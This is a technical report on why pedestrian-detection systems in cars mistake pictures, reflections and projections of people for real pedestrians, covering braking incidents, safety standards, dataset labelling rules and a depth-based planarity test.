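# Pictures, reflections and projections of people mistaken for pedestrians

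## Why does a detector report a pedestrian where there is only an image of one?

Pedestrian detection software finds people on foot in data from a vehicle's sensors, most often a camera. Carmakers use it for automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts a collision. Robotaxi developers use it in automated driving systems, which do all the driving and, in normal service, have no human driver watching the road as a backup. In both, the software sometimes reports a pedestrian where there is only an image of a person. Here, "image of a person" means any picture, reflection or projection of one, whether it comes from a poster, bus advert, video screen, shop window or projector.

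The error arises from what a camera records and what a detector learns from it. Researchers have known about it for years. *Vulnerable road user detection* (Mannion, 2019), a survey of methods for finding pedestrians and cyclists, lists reflections, clothes in shop windows and large adverts with people in them among the sources of false detections.

### From pixels to boxes

A camera frame is a grid of pixels, each holding numbers for the colour and brightness of the light from one direction. An object detector takes this grid and outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes. Each box has a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score.

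Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe how YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors, works in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They built a YOLO detector into SMIRK, an open-source automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. The first part of the neural network extracts features from the frame, the middle part combines them to handle objects of different sizes, and the last part produces boxes and class probabilities. YOLO divides the frame into cells, proposes boxes for each cell, and removes duplicates. Other detectors first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each region.

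Developers don't write rules for what a person looks like, but train the network on frames in which people have already marked the pedestrians, and adjust it until its boxes match the marks. Mannion describes how such networks build complex concepts from simple ones, combining edges into contours, contours into body parts, and body parts into a person. A good photograph of a person has the same edges, contours and parts.

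*Three-dimensional reconstruction using SFM for actual pedestrian classification* (Gomez-Donoso, Castano-Amoros and colleagues, 2023) states that a detector that works on flat images gives a real person and a person on a billboard the same label. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) shows a standard detector marking the people in a billboard advert as pedestrians, and another detector doing the same with an advert on a bus. Each example is a single picture, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

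### What a single frame leaves out

In a simple camera, the height of an object on the sensor is

h = f × H / Z

where H is the object's real height, Z its distance and f the focal length of the lens. Only the ratio of height to distance reaches the sensor. With the dimensions that Borg and colleagues give for SMIRK's simulated camera, a person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres fills about 76 of the 480 rows of pixels. A 3.4-metre figure on a billboard 40 metres away fills the same 76 rows. A life-size photograph at 20 metres matches the person in both size and distance, which leaves only the print quality, the lighting and the surroundings to tell them apart.

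*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an assessment of how an established car-safety standard applies to learned software, describes a pedestrian classifier as a function from an array of pixels to "yes" or "no". Because a function returns one answer for each input, if a person and a photograph produced identical arrays, the classifier would be wrong about one of them, however long it was trained. Real frames are rarely identical, since they may also show the border of a poster or the wheels of the bus that carries the picture. A detector could learn such cues, but only from training frames in which pictures of people are labelled differently from real people, and datasets vary in how they label such pictures.

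Software can also estimate distance from a single frame using patterns in its training data, but those patterns can mislead it. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and large adverts that look three-dimensional, about 8% of them billboard-like. All six single-image depth models they compared predicted solid shapes on flat surfaces. In one road scene, Depth Anything V2, a leading model, correctly treated the road as flat when given the whole frame, but predicted nonexistent obstacles when given only a crop around the painted area. The photographs show deliberate illusions, so an ordinary poster may mislead the models less.

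A second camera helps, though the evidence is mixed. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, tested single-camera, two-camera and multi-view methods on almost 3,000 scenes and reported that various illusions fooled all three types. Nguyen and colleagues read the same results more favourably, noting that standard two-camera methods did very well on richly textured pictures, as opposed to mirrors and glass.

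### From a box to the brakes

A false positive occurs when the system reports a pedestrian where no person is physically present, and a false negative occurs when it misses someone who is present. Benchmark studies count these errors slightly differently. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) also counts a box that fits a real person badly as a false positive, and a person whose box scored too low as a false negative.

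Developers choose the score above which a detector reports a pedestrian. Raising this threshold reduces false detections but makes the detector miss more real people. It is a poor way to reject posters, because the people whom detectors missed in the 2016 analysis were often small in the frame or partly hidden, and a large, sharp advert may well score higher than they do.

A single box in one frame should not be enough to make the car brake. Tracking software links boxes from successive frames into one object and estimates its position and speed. Prediction software extends the object's path a few seconds ahead. If that path meets the car's, the system divides the distance to the object by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes when that time gets too short.

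SMIRK runs these steps in a different order. Its radar first detects any object on a collision course. When the time to collision falls below four seconds (about 78 metres from a stationary object at SMIRK's maximum speed of 70 km/h), the camera software checks whether the object is a pedestrian. SMIRK then checks for implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, and for camera input unlike the training data. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

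A life-size figure on the back of a bus can pass most of these checks. The detector reports it in frame after frame, so tracking tends to confirm it. Mannion notes that tracking does help with reflections that appear in one frame and vanish in the next, and that software can reject figures that do not stand on the ground. But a printed figure whose feet end close to the road may pass that check too. The system cannot reject a figure just because it is still, since an AEB must also brake for a person standing still in the road. SMIRK's radar offers little protection if the car is closing on a bus ahead, because the bus is a real object on a collision course and the camera supplies the label "pedestrian".

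Mistaking a picture on a bus for a pedestrian matters more when the bus is in the next lane or at the kerb than when it is directly ahead, where braking may be right anyway. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* points out that an automated driving system plans more cautiously around pedestrians because their next movement is hard to predict. A system that mistakes a figure on a bus shelter for someone about to step out may therefore slow the car when nothing solid is in its way. When an automated system brakes for a hazard that does not exist, this is called phantom braking. *EyeDAS* (2022) repeats an account of a Tesla braking this way for a person pictured on a bus.

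### Four kinds of image

Figures printed or painted on billboards, posters, bus wraps and walls are flat or gently curved. They hold one pose and move only when the surface does. Figures on screens are just as flat, but they can walk, turn and change size. Both kinds are depictions, meaning that no person is at that place.

A projected figure is light on a surface, such as a wall or a stretch of open road with nothing on it to hit. Nassi and colleagues use the word "phantom" for a two-dimensional representation that someone uses to deceive a driver-assistance system. The word implies an attacker, but most printed images of people on a street are advertisements.

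A reflection in glass, polished metal or a mirror shows a real person in a place where that person is not. It moves as the person moves, and it complicates distance measurement because light from a mirror appears to come from a point behind the glass.

The main difference among these images is that only a reflection comes from a real person nearby. A system that correctly identifies a picture or projection can therefore ignore it without missing a real pedestrian. A reflected person may be on the opposite pavement, or around a corner and about to walk into the road. The reported position is wrong, but the reflection is still good evidence that someone is there. If a parked van blocks the direct view, the reflection may be the camera's only evidence of that person.

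Shop mannequins fit none of these groups. They are solid, so a test for flatness would not reject them.

### A hazard without a fault

In all these cases the camera may be working perfectly and the software running as its developers wrote it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers systems that have no hardware or software fault but still behave dangerously, for instance because they perceive their surroundings wrongly. Its companion series, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults. ISO marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025.

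In the ISO standard, a functional insufficiency is either a gap in the developers' written description of the system (an "insufficiency of specification") or a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range (a "performance insufficiency"). A triggering condition is the circumstance that activates this weakness. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the misreading.

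A detector that cannot tell a flat figure from a solid one has this weakness on every trip, usually without consequence. It can report a pedestrian who isn't there when a bus pulls out with an advert showing a life-size walking figure on its rear panel, in even light and at an angle that hides the advert's edge. The triggering condition is the whole combination. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which sets out a method for analysing errors of this kind, likewise counts a missed object as part of the trigger, along with bad weather, an unusual appearance or anything else that contributed.

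The specification may also be at fault. If nobody wrote down that a picture of a person is not a pedestrian, the engineers had no instruction to design or test for the difference. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two kinds of insufficiency as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A better sensor does not fix an incomplete requirement.

Borg and colleagues note that the standard excludes deliberate attacks. It would therefore not cover a figure that someone projects onto the road to stop cars, though it would presumably cover the same figure at a light festival.

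### Requirements and the word "pedestrian"

A perception requirement states what the perception software must report, under which conditions and with how much error, in terms that a test can check. SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned this into targets for the camera software, which apply once the radar puts the time to collision below four seconds:

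- It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Its false positives per image may not exceed 0.1% within 80 metres.
- It must place pedestrians to within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame.

Each target depends on what the testers count as a pedestrian. Suppose a test contains 100 people and 10 posters of people, and a detector reports all 110. It has made no errors if the posters count as pedestrians, but ten false positives if they don't. A better detector would report only the 100 people, but if the posters count, it would have missed 9% of the "pedestrians" and exceeded a 7% limit on misses.

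Dictionary definitions do not settle what a detector should count as a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. It then tries "person", which leads to "human", but none of these definitions gives software something it could check in an image. The white paper concludes that developers must treat the training dataset as part of the specification, because the examples supply what the definitions omit. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian more exactly, as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. That excludes a poster if "person" means a physical body, but it does not specify how software should recognise one.

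Partial definitions of a pedestrian run into the same problem. One condition in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* is that anything standing with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian. The pixels of a figure on a poster fit that description. Another condition, that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, would exclude a giant on a billboard, but only if the system knew how far away the billboard was. The same work suggests using context to rule out any figure in a shop window, since it may be a mannequin. This rule would also catch many reflections, but it would discard a real person standing in front of the window unless the system could tell which side of the glass the person was on.

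SMIRK's requirement on false positives is that the software shall reject false input "that does not resemble the training data". This wording makes sense for the animals and traffic cones that Borg and colleagues had in mind. But a photograph of a pedestrian closely resembles the training data, so a system could meet the requirement and still brake for the person pictured on the bus.

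## Have images of people made vehicles brake?

At least one experiment and a few road incidents suggest that images of people have made vehicles brake, but the evidence from public roads is limited. A car that slows near a picture of a person may have slowed for the bus carrying the picture, or for traffic ahead. A convincing case needs evidence that the vehicle braked and some reason to think the picture caused it.

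### The bus advert for *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*

In February 2026, news outlets reported a story told by John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles. He said a driverless car had made an emergency stop because it mistook the actors on a bus advert for real people. The advert, for the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, was life-size, he said, "but to an AI, it was human beings". The fullest version of the story is in Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*, which takes McDermid's words from the Daily Mail, which took them from the Daily Telegraph.

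McDermid did brief journalists on driverless taxis at about that time. The Science Media Centre's summary of the briefing, *Driverless taxis coming to London*, lists him as one of four speakers but does not mention the advert. The news reports do not date the incident or name the operator. Only Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying the Daily Express, places it on a London street. Antena 3 also credits "researchers" at York, which makes one man's anecdote sound like a research finding. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* says no injuries were reported.

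In its headline, Guessing Headlights blames Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, but it admits in the article that McDermid did not name the company. The dates also make it unlikely that the car was a Waymo in London. The film came out in 2015, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project. By the time people spotted Waymo's cars in London in late 2025, an advert for the film would have been ten years out of date. Guessing Headlights also suggests that criticism of Waymo's behaviour around school buses had made its cars too cautious, but nothing in McDermid's story supports that.

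If the bus carried the advert while the film was in cinemas, the car was an early prototype, so its mistake is weak evidence about the robotaxis now in service. McDermid is well placed to hear of such an incident, and a detector could easily make this error. But without the operator's name, a date or a trial report, outsiders cannot check what the car detected or why it stopped.

### A radio host on a Sydney bus

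In Sydney in September 2020, Tesla's Autopilot mistook a bus advert for a pedestrian. The advert showed Ben Fordham, the host of a breakfast radio programme. David Jones, an electronics engineer who runs the EEVblog channel on YouTube, showed the mistake in a video. Autopilot is a driver-assistance function that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020) relied on the video and a tweet, which said the system took Fordham for someone about to step out from behind the bus and "kept stopping the car". Automotive World's *The limits of computer vision are coming into sharp focus* also says the car came to a standstill. *EyeDAS* repeats a story about a Tesla and a bus, which may be the same incident.

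Automotive World puts the picture on the side of the bus, while B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* puts it on the back. If it was on the back, the car may have stopped simply because the bus ahead did.

B&T also refers to "Tesla cars" in the plural but identifies only one, so the case rests on one owner's video. The video is better evidence than McDermid's story because viewers can see what Jones recorded, but it cannot show which detection made the software brake.

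### Billboards in China

In May 2023, an L7 made by the Beijing carmaker Li Auto made an emergency stop on a national road in China after its driver-assistance system mistook a picture of the sprinter Su Bingtian on a billboard for a real person. The incident appears as background in two reports of a later crash in China that also involved a Li Auto car: Wu (2024), *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says*, and a Chinese newspaper story, 海峡都市报's *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024). Wu calls the 2023 incident an accident, but neither report mentions a collision in it. Neither explains how anyone established that the picture caused the stop.

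The later crash is much better documented, but the picture showed a vehicle. In 2024 a Li Auto L9 Pro, driving on an expressway in Hubei province with its driver assistance on, braked suddenly as it approached a billboard with a picture of a small truck. The car behind ran into it. According to 海峡都市报, the airbags opened and the L9's driver suffered minor injuries to the hand and face. Wu reports that Li Auto investigated and concluded that the system had mistaken the picture for a real truck. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* gives the speed as just under 50 mph (80 km/h) and says the company promised to improve its emergency-braking software.

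In this case the manufacturer itself blamed an image for the braking, and a collision followed, so a picture can cause a crash on a public road. A picture of a person might not have had the same effect, because developers may set different braking rules for pedestrians and vehicles.

The crash is poor evidence about lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing its own laser pulses, because the car probably had none. Li Auto's customer service told reporters that the L9 Pro recognises obstacles with cameras and millimetre-wave radar, and The Autopian notes in a caption that cheaper versions of the L9 omit lidar. The Autopian still concluded that even lidar had not prevented the error.

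It does illustrate a weakness of combining a camera with radar. An expert Wu interviewed described this kind of radar as precise but less sensitive to stationary objects. When the camera detects a stationary truck and the radar detects nothing, the truck could still be real, so the system may brake based on the camera alone.

The billboard's height should have helped the system recognise that the image was not a pedestrian. An engineer who works on automated driving told 海峡都市报 that checking whether an object touches the ground can rule out some of these false detections, and that a system with several cameras could measure an object's height above the road. The engineer said such errors were fairly common in driver-assistance systems but gave no figures. Wu also writes that cars from Xpeng, Nio, Aito and Tesla have had similar accidents, but gives no date, place or picture for any of them,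 so these reports add little evidence.

Li Auto's customer service pointed out that the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, but this offers limited protection against a false emergency stop. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, loses about 29 km/h every second, so at expressway speed much of the danger to the car behind arises before a surprised driver can react. McDermid reportedly gave the same warning about driverless cars, which may have nobody at the wheel.

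### A projected pedestrian

On an ordinary road, it is hard to tell whether a vehicle brakes because of a picture or because of the object it appears on. Projecting the picture onto open road avoids this problem.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a paper on advanced driver-assistance systems, Ben Nassi and colleagues projected a human figure onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X. The car had "hardware 2.5", a set of sensors and computers that Tesla introduced in 2017. It treated the figure as a person and slowed from 18 to 14 mph (29 to 23 km/h). The car had a forward radar as well as cameras, but it braked even though there was no solid object ahead.

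This is the clearest evidence that an image of a person can make a production car brake. However, the car slowed by only about 6 km/h, whereas McDermid described an emergency stop. The researchers were also trying to deceive the car, and they tested the projected pedestrian on only one car model, so their result cannot be used to estimate how often cars would brake for an ordinary poster.

In further tests reported the same year, the team made a Tesla with the next generation of hardware stop for a stop sign that appeared briefly in a video on a digital billboard. They did not retest the projected pedestrian in this experiment. Tesla has since replaced the older hardware and much of its driving software, so the pedestrian result describes an earlier system. The researchers also proposed a countermeasure, GhostBusters, which checks for evidence that a detected object is not real.

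### Detections that did not lead to braking

Other evidence shows only that a detector made a mistake. In the bus-advert example from *bAdvertisement*, a detector built on the ResNet image-recognition network analysed a picture, and no car acted on the result.

*bAdvertisement* also tested a printed advert on the road, but the advert contained a hidden road sign rather than a person. The test car's Mobileye 630 PRO, which warns the driver but does not brake, gave a false warning to slow down.

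Flat images have also made cars brake without any attacker involved. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a Tesla that slowed and stopped unexpectedly when it took a restaurant's roadside logo for a stop sign. However, a car responds differently to a stop sign than to a pedestrian, because it has to stop at the sign without predicting whether anyone will step into its path.

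A car can detect people who aren't there without braking for them. In a widely shared video from 2023, a Li Auto car in an empty cemetery displayed people all around it, some walking and some cycling. 海峡都市报 says the car was parked, while The Autopian says it was driving past. Neither mentions braking, and a parked car would have no need to brake. Li Auto blamed the limits of its sensors. No one identified a picture or reflection that might have produced the figures, so the video may not involve images of people.

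None of these road incidents involved a reflection of a person. Researchers have studied the false distance measurements that mirrors cause in lidar, but those experiments didn't test whether a car would brake for someone reflected in a shop window.

### Why the records rarely mention a picture

None of these accounts links a crash to an image of a person. Such crashes may be rare, or they could go unidentified in the records because the people who write the records seldom know what the software detected.

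Drivers often don't know why their car braked. In a letter to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2023), the owner of a Tesla Model Y less than a month old complained of "phantom breaking" and called the event "potentially near catastrophic". If a roadside poster sets off a stop like that, the driver may not notice the poster or may not connect it with the braking.

Regulators group complaints by what the car did. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 44 complaints under the subject "Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking". That subject would cover braking caused by a poster, a bridge, a shadow or a faulty sensor. Someone searching the database for posters would find only complaints whose writers had already guessed that a poster was the cause.

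Crash records have a similar gap. Police can often decide who was at fault in a rear-end collision without investigating what the software detected. In the Hubei crash, they held the L9's driver fully responsible. The billboard's role became public because the driver complained on social media, a video circulated and Li Auto looked into it. An emergency stop without a collision, like the one for Su Bingtian's picture, would usually produce no police record.

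News reports fill some of these gaps, but they tend to cover amusing cases. The pictures in the stories above showed a famous sprinter, a radio host, film actors and a fast-food logo. Clothing adverts with anonymous models are probably far more common, but a car braking for one would make a duller story.

The car's own data could settle most of these questions. A useful log would include the camera frames from the seconds before the stop, the list of detected objects and the object the software braked for. Engineers could then delete the false pedestrian from that list and rerun the braking software on the same recording. If the software no longer braked, they would know the false pedestrian had caused the stop, and the camera frames would show whether that detection came from a picture. Manufacturers and robotaxi operators are best placed to run this check because they have the software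 and usually the data.

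## How do datasets and benchmarks treat people in pictures and reflections?

Annotators who mark pedestrians in a detector's training frames need a rule for posters of people. That rule works as a requirement even if it never appears in the system's specification, because a detector trained on the labels tends to reproduce it, and departures from it count as errors on a benchmark that uses the same labels.

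### Rules for annotators

*EuroCity Persons* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2019) explicitly puts depictions of people, such as large posters, and reflections, such as those in shop windows, in a separate class. Annotators labelled real people behind glass as people and added a tag. If they doubted that a figure was a person, they drew an ignore region, where the benchmark counts detections as neither right nor wrong. The dataset has more than 238,000 labelled people in about 47,000 images, recorded from a moving vehicle in 31 European cities.

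By default, the benchmark counts a pedestrian detection on a poster or reflection as a false positive. Braun and colleagues call this policy strict and say they chose it with the application in mind. They say a more lenient policy, which ignores such detections, would be easy to apply because the labels already exist. The benchmark treats people behind glass as ignore regions, so finding or missing them does not affect a detector's score.

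*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* used a different rule in 2016 to relabel Caltech, a dataset of video from the streets of Los Angeles. Its annotators had to draw ignore regions around crowds, human shapes that are not people (such as posters and statues), and any area that might contain a person. The table compares the two rules.

| Figure in the frame | EuroCity Persons (2019) | Caltech, as relabelled in 2016 |
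|---|---|---|
| Poster | Separate class; false positive by default | Ignore region |
| Person on a video screen | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reflection | Same separate class as posters; false positive by default | Not stated |
| Statue | Not stated | Ignore region |
| Real person behind glass | Person, with a tag; ignored in scoring | Not stated |
| Figure the annotator cannot identify | Ignore region | Ignore region |

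When the rules don't cover a case, each annotator has to guess. A walking figure on a video screen presumably counts as a depiction, but an annotator who has been told only about posters might leave it unlabelled.

Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs, has an attribute for depictions that is separate from a box's class, so a picture of a person can be labelled "person" and also flagged as a depiction. Developers can use the flag to keep or remove these pictures, but those who read only the class will train their detector to report them as people. This matters for road vehicles too, because developers sometimes train a detector on general photographs before they train it on street scenes, as Braun and colleagues did with 3.2 million labelled people from Open Images.

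Whether a life-size advert is labelled as a person depends on the instructions to annotators, which can't be inferred from the name of the class. COCO, a collection of general photographs, has a "person" class, while nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, both recorded from vehicles, label pedestrians. Either word could include or exclude the advert. CityPersons, a set of 5,000 street images mostly from German cities, has about 31,500 labelled pedestrians and 13,200 ignore regions, but the second figure doesn't separate pictures of people from crowds or other excluded areas. A team that merges datasets without comparing their instructions may end up with the same advert labelled as a person in some frames and left as background in others.

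### What each policy teaches a detector

If annotators label the figure on a poster as a person, training makes the detector more likely to report that figure and others like it, and those detections count as correct on the benchmark.

If annotators leave the poster unlabelled, the training software treats it as background, which it samples for examples of what is not a person. The detector then learns to give the poster a low score, using cues such as its border. If the frame shows no such cue, the training examples contradict each other, and the detector may become less confident about real people too.

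Developers can use an ignore region to leave the poster out of training. The detector will probably still report the poster, because it has learned from real people that this kind of shape is a pedestrian.

Braun and colleagues did not compare these three policies for posters, but they did damage their training labels in several ways and measure the effect. Their main score was the log-average miss rate, which combines the share of pedestrians missed at nine different false-positive rates:

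LAMR = exp( (1/9) × Σ ln m(f) )

Here m(f) is the miss rate when the detector produces at most f false positives per image, and f runs from 0.01 to 1. Lower scores are better. With undamaged labels, the version of the detector used in these tests scored 9.4%.

In one test, the researchers labelled the 11,000 most confident false detections from a partly trained detector as pedestrians. This added one false pedestrian for every ten real ones and worsened the score to 12.7%. Randomly placed false boxes worsened it only to 9.9%, even with one for every two real pedestrians. Wrong labels therefore do much more harm when the object looks like a person, as a poster does. The 11,000 detections presumably included many other objects, so the test gives only a rough idea of the effect of labelling posters as people.

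Another test shows the risk of leaving real people unlabelled. When the researchers deleted a quarter of the pedestrian boxes, the score worsened to 11.7%. Training on a quarter less data gave 10.0%, so most of the damage came from using real people as examples of background. An annotator who mistakes a real person for a reflection and leaves them unlabelled makes the same kind of error.

The damage can be greater when developers use hard example mining, which concentrates training on the samples a detector gets most wrong. In a second type of detector, deleting a quarter of the boxes worsened the score by 3.0 points with hard example mining and 1.7 points without it. But the method should help a detector learn to reject correctly labelled posters, because they are among the background samples most likely to fool it.

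Ignore regions improved training overall, and removing them worsened the score from 9.4% to 10.9% (lower is better). But the regions in EuroCity Persons cover people too small to label, groups that annotators could not separate, and figures they were unsure about. Many of those are real people, so treating them as background would give the detector wrong training examples. A poster contains no real person, so this result only weakly supports putting posters in ignore regions.

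### One detector, different scores

The same detector output can score differently depending on how annotators treated pictures of people. Suppose a detector reports 40 pictured people as pedestrians in 100 frames. If the annotators left the pictures as background, all 40 detections count as false positives, or 0.4 per frame. If they drew ignore regions around the pictures, none count as false positives. If they labelled the pictures as people, all 40 count as correct.

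The labelling rule can also change the reported miss rate. Suppose the same detector also makes ten false detections on other things, such as lamp posts. Its total is then 0.1 false positives per frame with ignore regions and 0.5 without them. Benchmarks usually compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, so the developers would have to raise the confidence threshold to get from 0.5 down to 0.1, and the detector would miss more real people. A reader who saw only the two miss rates might think they came from different detectors, one better than the other at finding pedestrians.

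Ignore regions are suitable for comparing how well detectors find people, but not for testing unnecessary braking, because they remove from the score detections that could make a car brake. An ignore region drawn around a whole shop front can also hide false detections triggered by other objects. In EuroCity Persons, a detection that matches no labelled person isn't penalised if more than half of it lies in an ignore region.

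If a dataset labels images of people as a separate class, researchers can calculate the score under both policies. In the example, they could report 0.5 false positives per frame under the strict policy and 0.1 under the lenient one, and attribute the difference of 0.4 to pictures.

### The 2016 failure analysis

Benchmark scores do not show what a detector mistook for a person, so researchers sometimes sort the errors by hand. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* did this for Checkerboards, then one of the best detectors on Caltech. At a threshold that gave one false positive for every ten frames, the detector produced 402 false positives in the test set, which the paper sorted into eleven categories.

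The categories fell into three groups. Background errors, where the detection touched no labelled person, were the most common. Vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights caused most of them. Localisation errors, where a detection overlapped a labelled person but fitted badly, were mostly second detections of the same person. The third group was mistakes in the dataset's labels.

The researchers did not discuss pictured people separately in these results. Under their rules, a detection on an unmarked poster would belong in the third group, because the annotators should have drawn an ignore region there. Missing ignore regions accounted for most of that group, but such a region could also surround a crowd, a statue or a shape nobody could identify, so the size of the group is weak evidence of how often the detector mistook posters for people. This way of sorting also counts a detection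 on a poster as the annotators' mistake, when a carmaker would want to know that the detector had reported a pedestrian.

The analysis is now mainly of historical interest because Checkerboards combined hand-designed image features with decision trees, whereas modern detectors learn their features. Tree leaves, for example, may be a much smaller problem for a modern detector.

The researchers also found that, for one detector, correcting which things were labeled as people helped far more than drawing the boxes precisely. When they turned doubtful pedestrian boxes in the training data into ignore regions and added people the original annotators had missed, the detector's miss rate on the corrected labels fell from 33.0% to 25.9%. Making the boxes fit more exactly as well lowered it only to 25.7%.

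### Ghost detections

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), Feifel, Franke and colleagues sort false positives by a fixed rule instead of by eye. Feifel and colleagues had already presented the method at a workshop in July 2022. They applied it to CityPersons and to 44 detectors from 11 training runs of each of four network designs.

Their rule uses the position of each false detection relative to the labelled people:

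- A scale error has roughly the right centre but the wrong size. The centre may be off by at most 20% of the person's width and 20% of the person's height.
- A localisation error is not a scale error but still overlaps a labelled person. The shared area must be at least a quarter of the total area that the two boxes cover.
- A ghost detection is any other false positive.

Feifel and colleagues borrowed the word "ghost" from automotive radar. They argue that ghost detections disrupt an automated driving system most, because a badly placed box around a real person at least indicates that someone is there. At the threshold where each detector missed the fewest nearby pedestrians, even the best one produced 0.48 ghosts per image.

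None of these categories is specific to images of people. A detection on a poster counts as a ghost detection, as do detections on tree trunks and traffic lights, unless a real person stands close enough for the boxes to overlap. If the annotators drew an ignore region around the poster, the detection is excluded before the sorting.

Reflections fit the scheme even less well. Feifel and colleagues describe ghost detections as random and unrelated to the presence of pedestrians, but a reflection of a pedestrian depends on one being present. If the person is standing next to the shop window, the box around the reflection may overlap the person's own box enough to count as a localisation error. If the person is across the street, the detection counts as a ghost. The category therefore depends on how far the reflection appears from the person, which has little to do with why the detector made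 the mistake.

### The value of a separate class

Braun and colleagues could separate these errors in 2019 because their annotators had labelled depictions and reflections. They sorted their best detector's false positives by type at many thresholds, ranging from about six false positives per image down to 0.004. Raising the threshold removed other errors faster, so depictions and reflections made up a growing share of those that remained. This supports the earlier argument that a strict threshold is a poor way to reject people in sharp adverts.

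Their count probably understates the problem, because they classed any false detection that touched a labelled person's box as a localisation error. They would therefore not have counted a reflection right beside the person as a reflection.

A separate class might also improve training. Braun and colleagues tested this with cyclists and other riders, whom detectors often confuse with pedestrians. When the benchmark counted such confusion as an error, a detector trained only on pedestrians scored 11.0%, while one that learned riders as a second class scored 10.3% (lower is better). They suggested doing the same with depictions and reflections but did not report a test. The gain there could be smaller, because a bicycle is easier to see than the edge of a large poster.

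A detector trained with a single class for depictions and reflections would learn to treat them alike, although only a reflection is evidence of a real person nearby. Separate labels would avoid this, but annotators would have to make a harder distinction.

### Costs and disagreement

Drawing extra boxes takes time, but deciding what they contain may be harder. A face in a shop window might belong to a customer inside, a passer-by reflected in the glass or a model on a poster. EuroCity Persons ignores a detection of the customer but counts a detection of the reflection or the poster as a false positive. If the annotator decides that the figure is someone standing in front of the window, the same detection counts as correct.

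Braun and colleagues had a second team review the labels, and they estimated that annotators had missed 0.7% of pedestrians in the test set. They also had three more people relabel 1,000 fully visible pedestrians. For figures up to 200 pixels tall, the edges of the new boxes differed from the originals by less than 1.4 pixels on average. Annotators agreed on where people were and which way they faced, but the published checks do not show how often two annotators would agree that a figure was a reflection.

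Overall agreement between annotators could hide the difficulty of labelling images of people, because such images are rare. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 figures, of which 980 are real people and 20 are images. If they agree on every real person but on only 10 of the images, their overall agreement is 99%, but their agreement on the images is 50%, which is the number that matters to anyone using the new labels. A dataset team should therefore measure agreement on a sample chosen to contain many posters, screens and windows.

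Video can help annotators settle some doubtful cases. Those who relabelled Caltech could watch the full recording to decide whether a person was present, and a figure that moves along with a bus for several seconds is probably part of an advert. EuroCity Persons contains only one frame for every four seconds of recording, so its users have much less information about motion. Labels based on video also make the test harder for a detector that processes one frame at a time, since the annotator may have relied on movement that a single frame doesn't show.

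Some figures will remain unclear even on video. Labeling them "uncertain" would keep them apart from confirmed pictures, so testers could calculate the score with and without them. If a detector met its false-positive limit only without the uncertain figures, the developers would know which frames to examine again.

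## Can measured depth expose a printed or projected figure?

Labelling pictures of people separately helps a detector only when the frame shows some difference between a picture and a person. A life-size advert may look just like a person in the frame, but it is flat. A person is about 25 centimetres deep and usually stands some distance in front of the background, while a printed figure lies on the same surface as its background. Software that measures the distance to many points on a figure can use this difference if its measurements are precise enough at the figure's distance.

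### A planarity test with one camera

Gomez-Donoso and colleagues built a test of this kind for an ordinary colour camera. It relies on structure from motion, a technique that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from pictures taken at different places. As a car moves, near points shift across the frame more than far ones, and software works back from those shifts to the position of each point. The program follows these steps:

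1. It takes eight successive frames, finds distinctive points and matches them between frames. From the matches it computes a cloud of 3D points and the camera's position for each frame.
2. YOLOv3, an older version of the YOLO detector, draws a box around everything in the last frame that looks like a person, including posters.
3. The program projects the 3D points into that frame and collects the points that fall inside each box.
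4. Because a rectangular box also takes in some wall and pavement, the program removes points whose depth is far from the average in the box.
5. An algorithm called RANSAC (random sample consensus) picks three of the remaining points at random, puts a plane through them and counts the points close to it. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps the plane with the most points.
6. If that plane is upright and holds more than a set share of the points, the program classes the figure as background. Otherwise it classes the figure as a real person.

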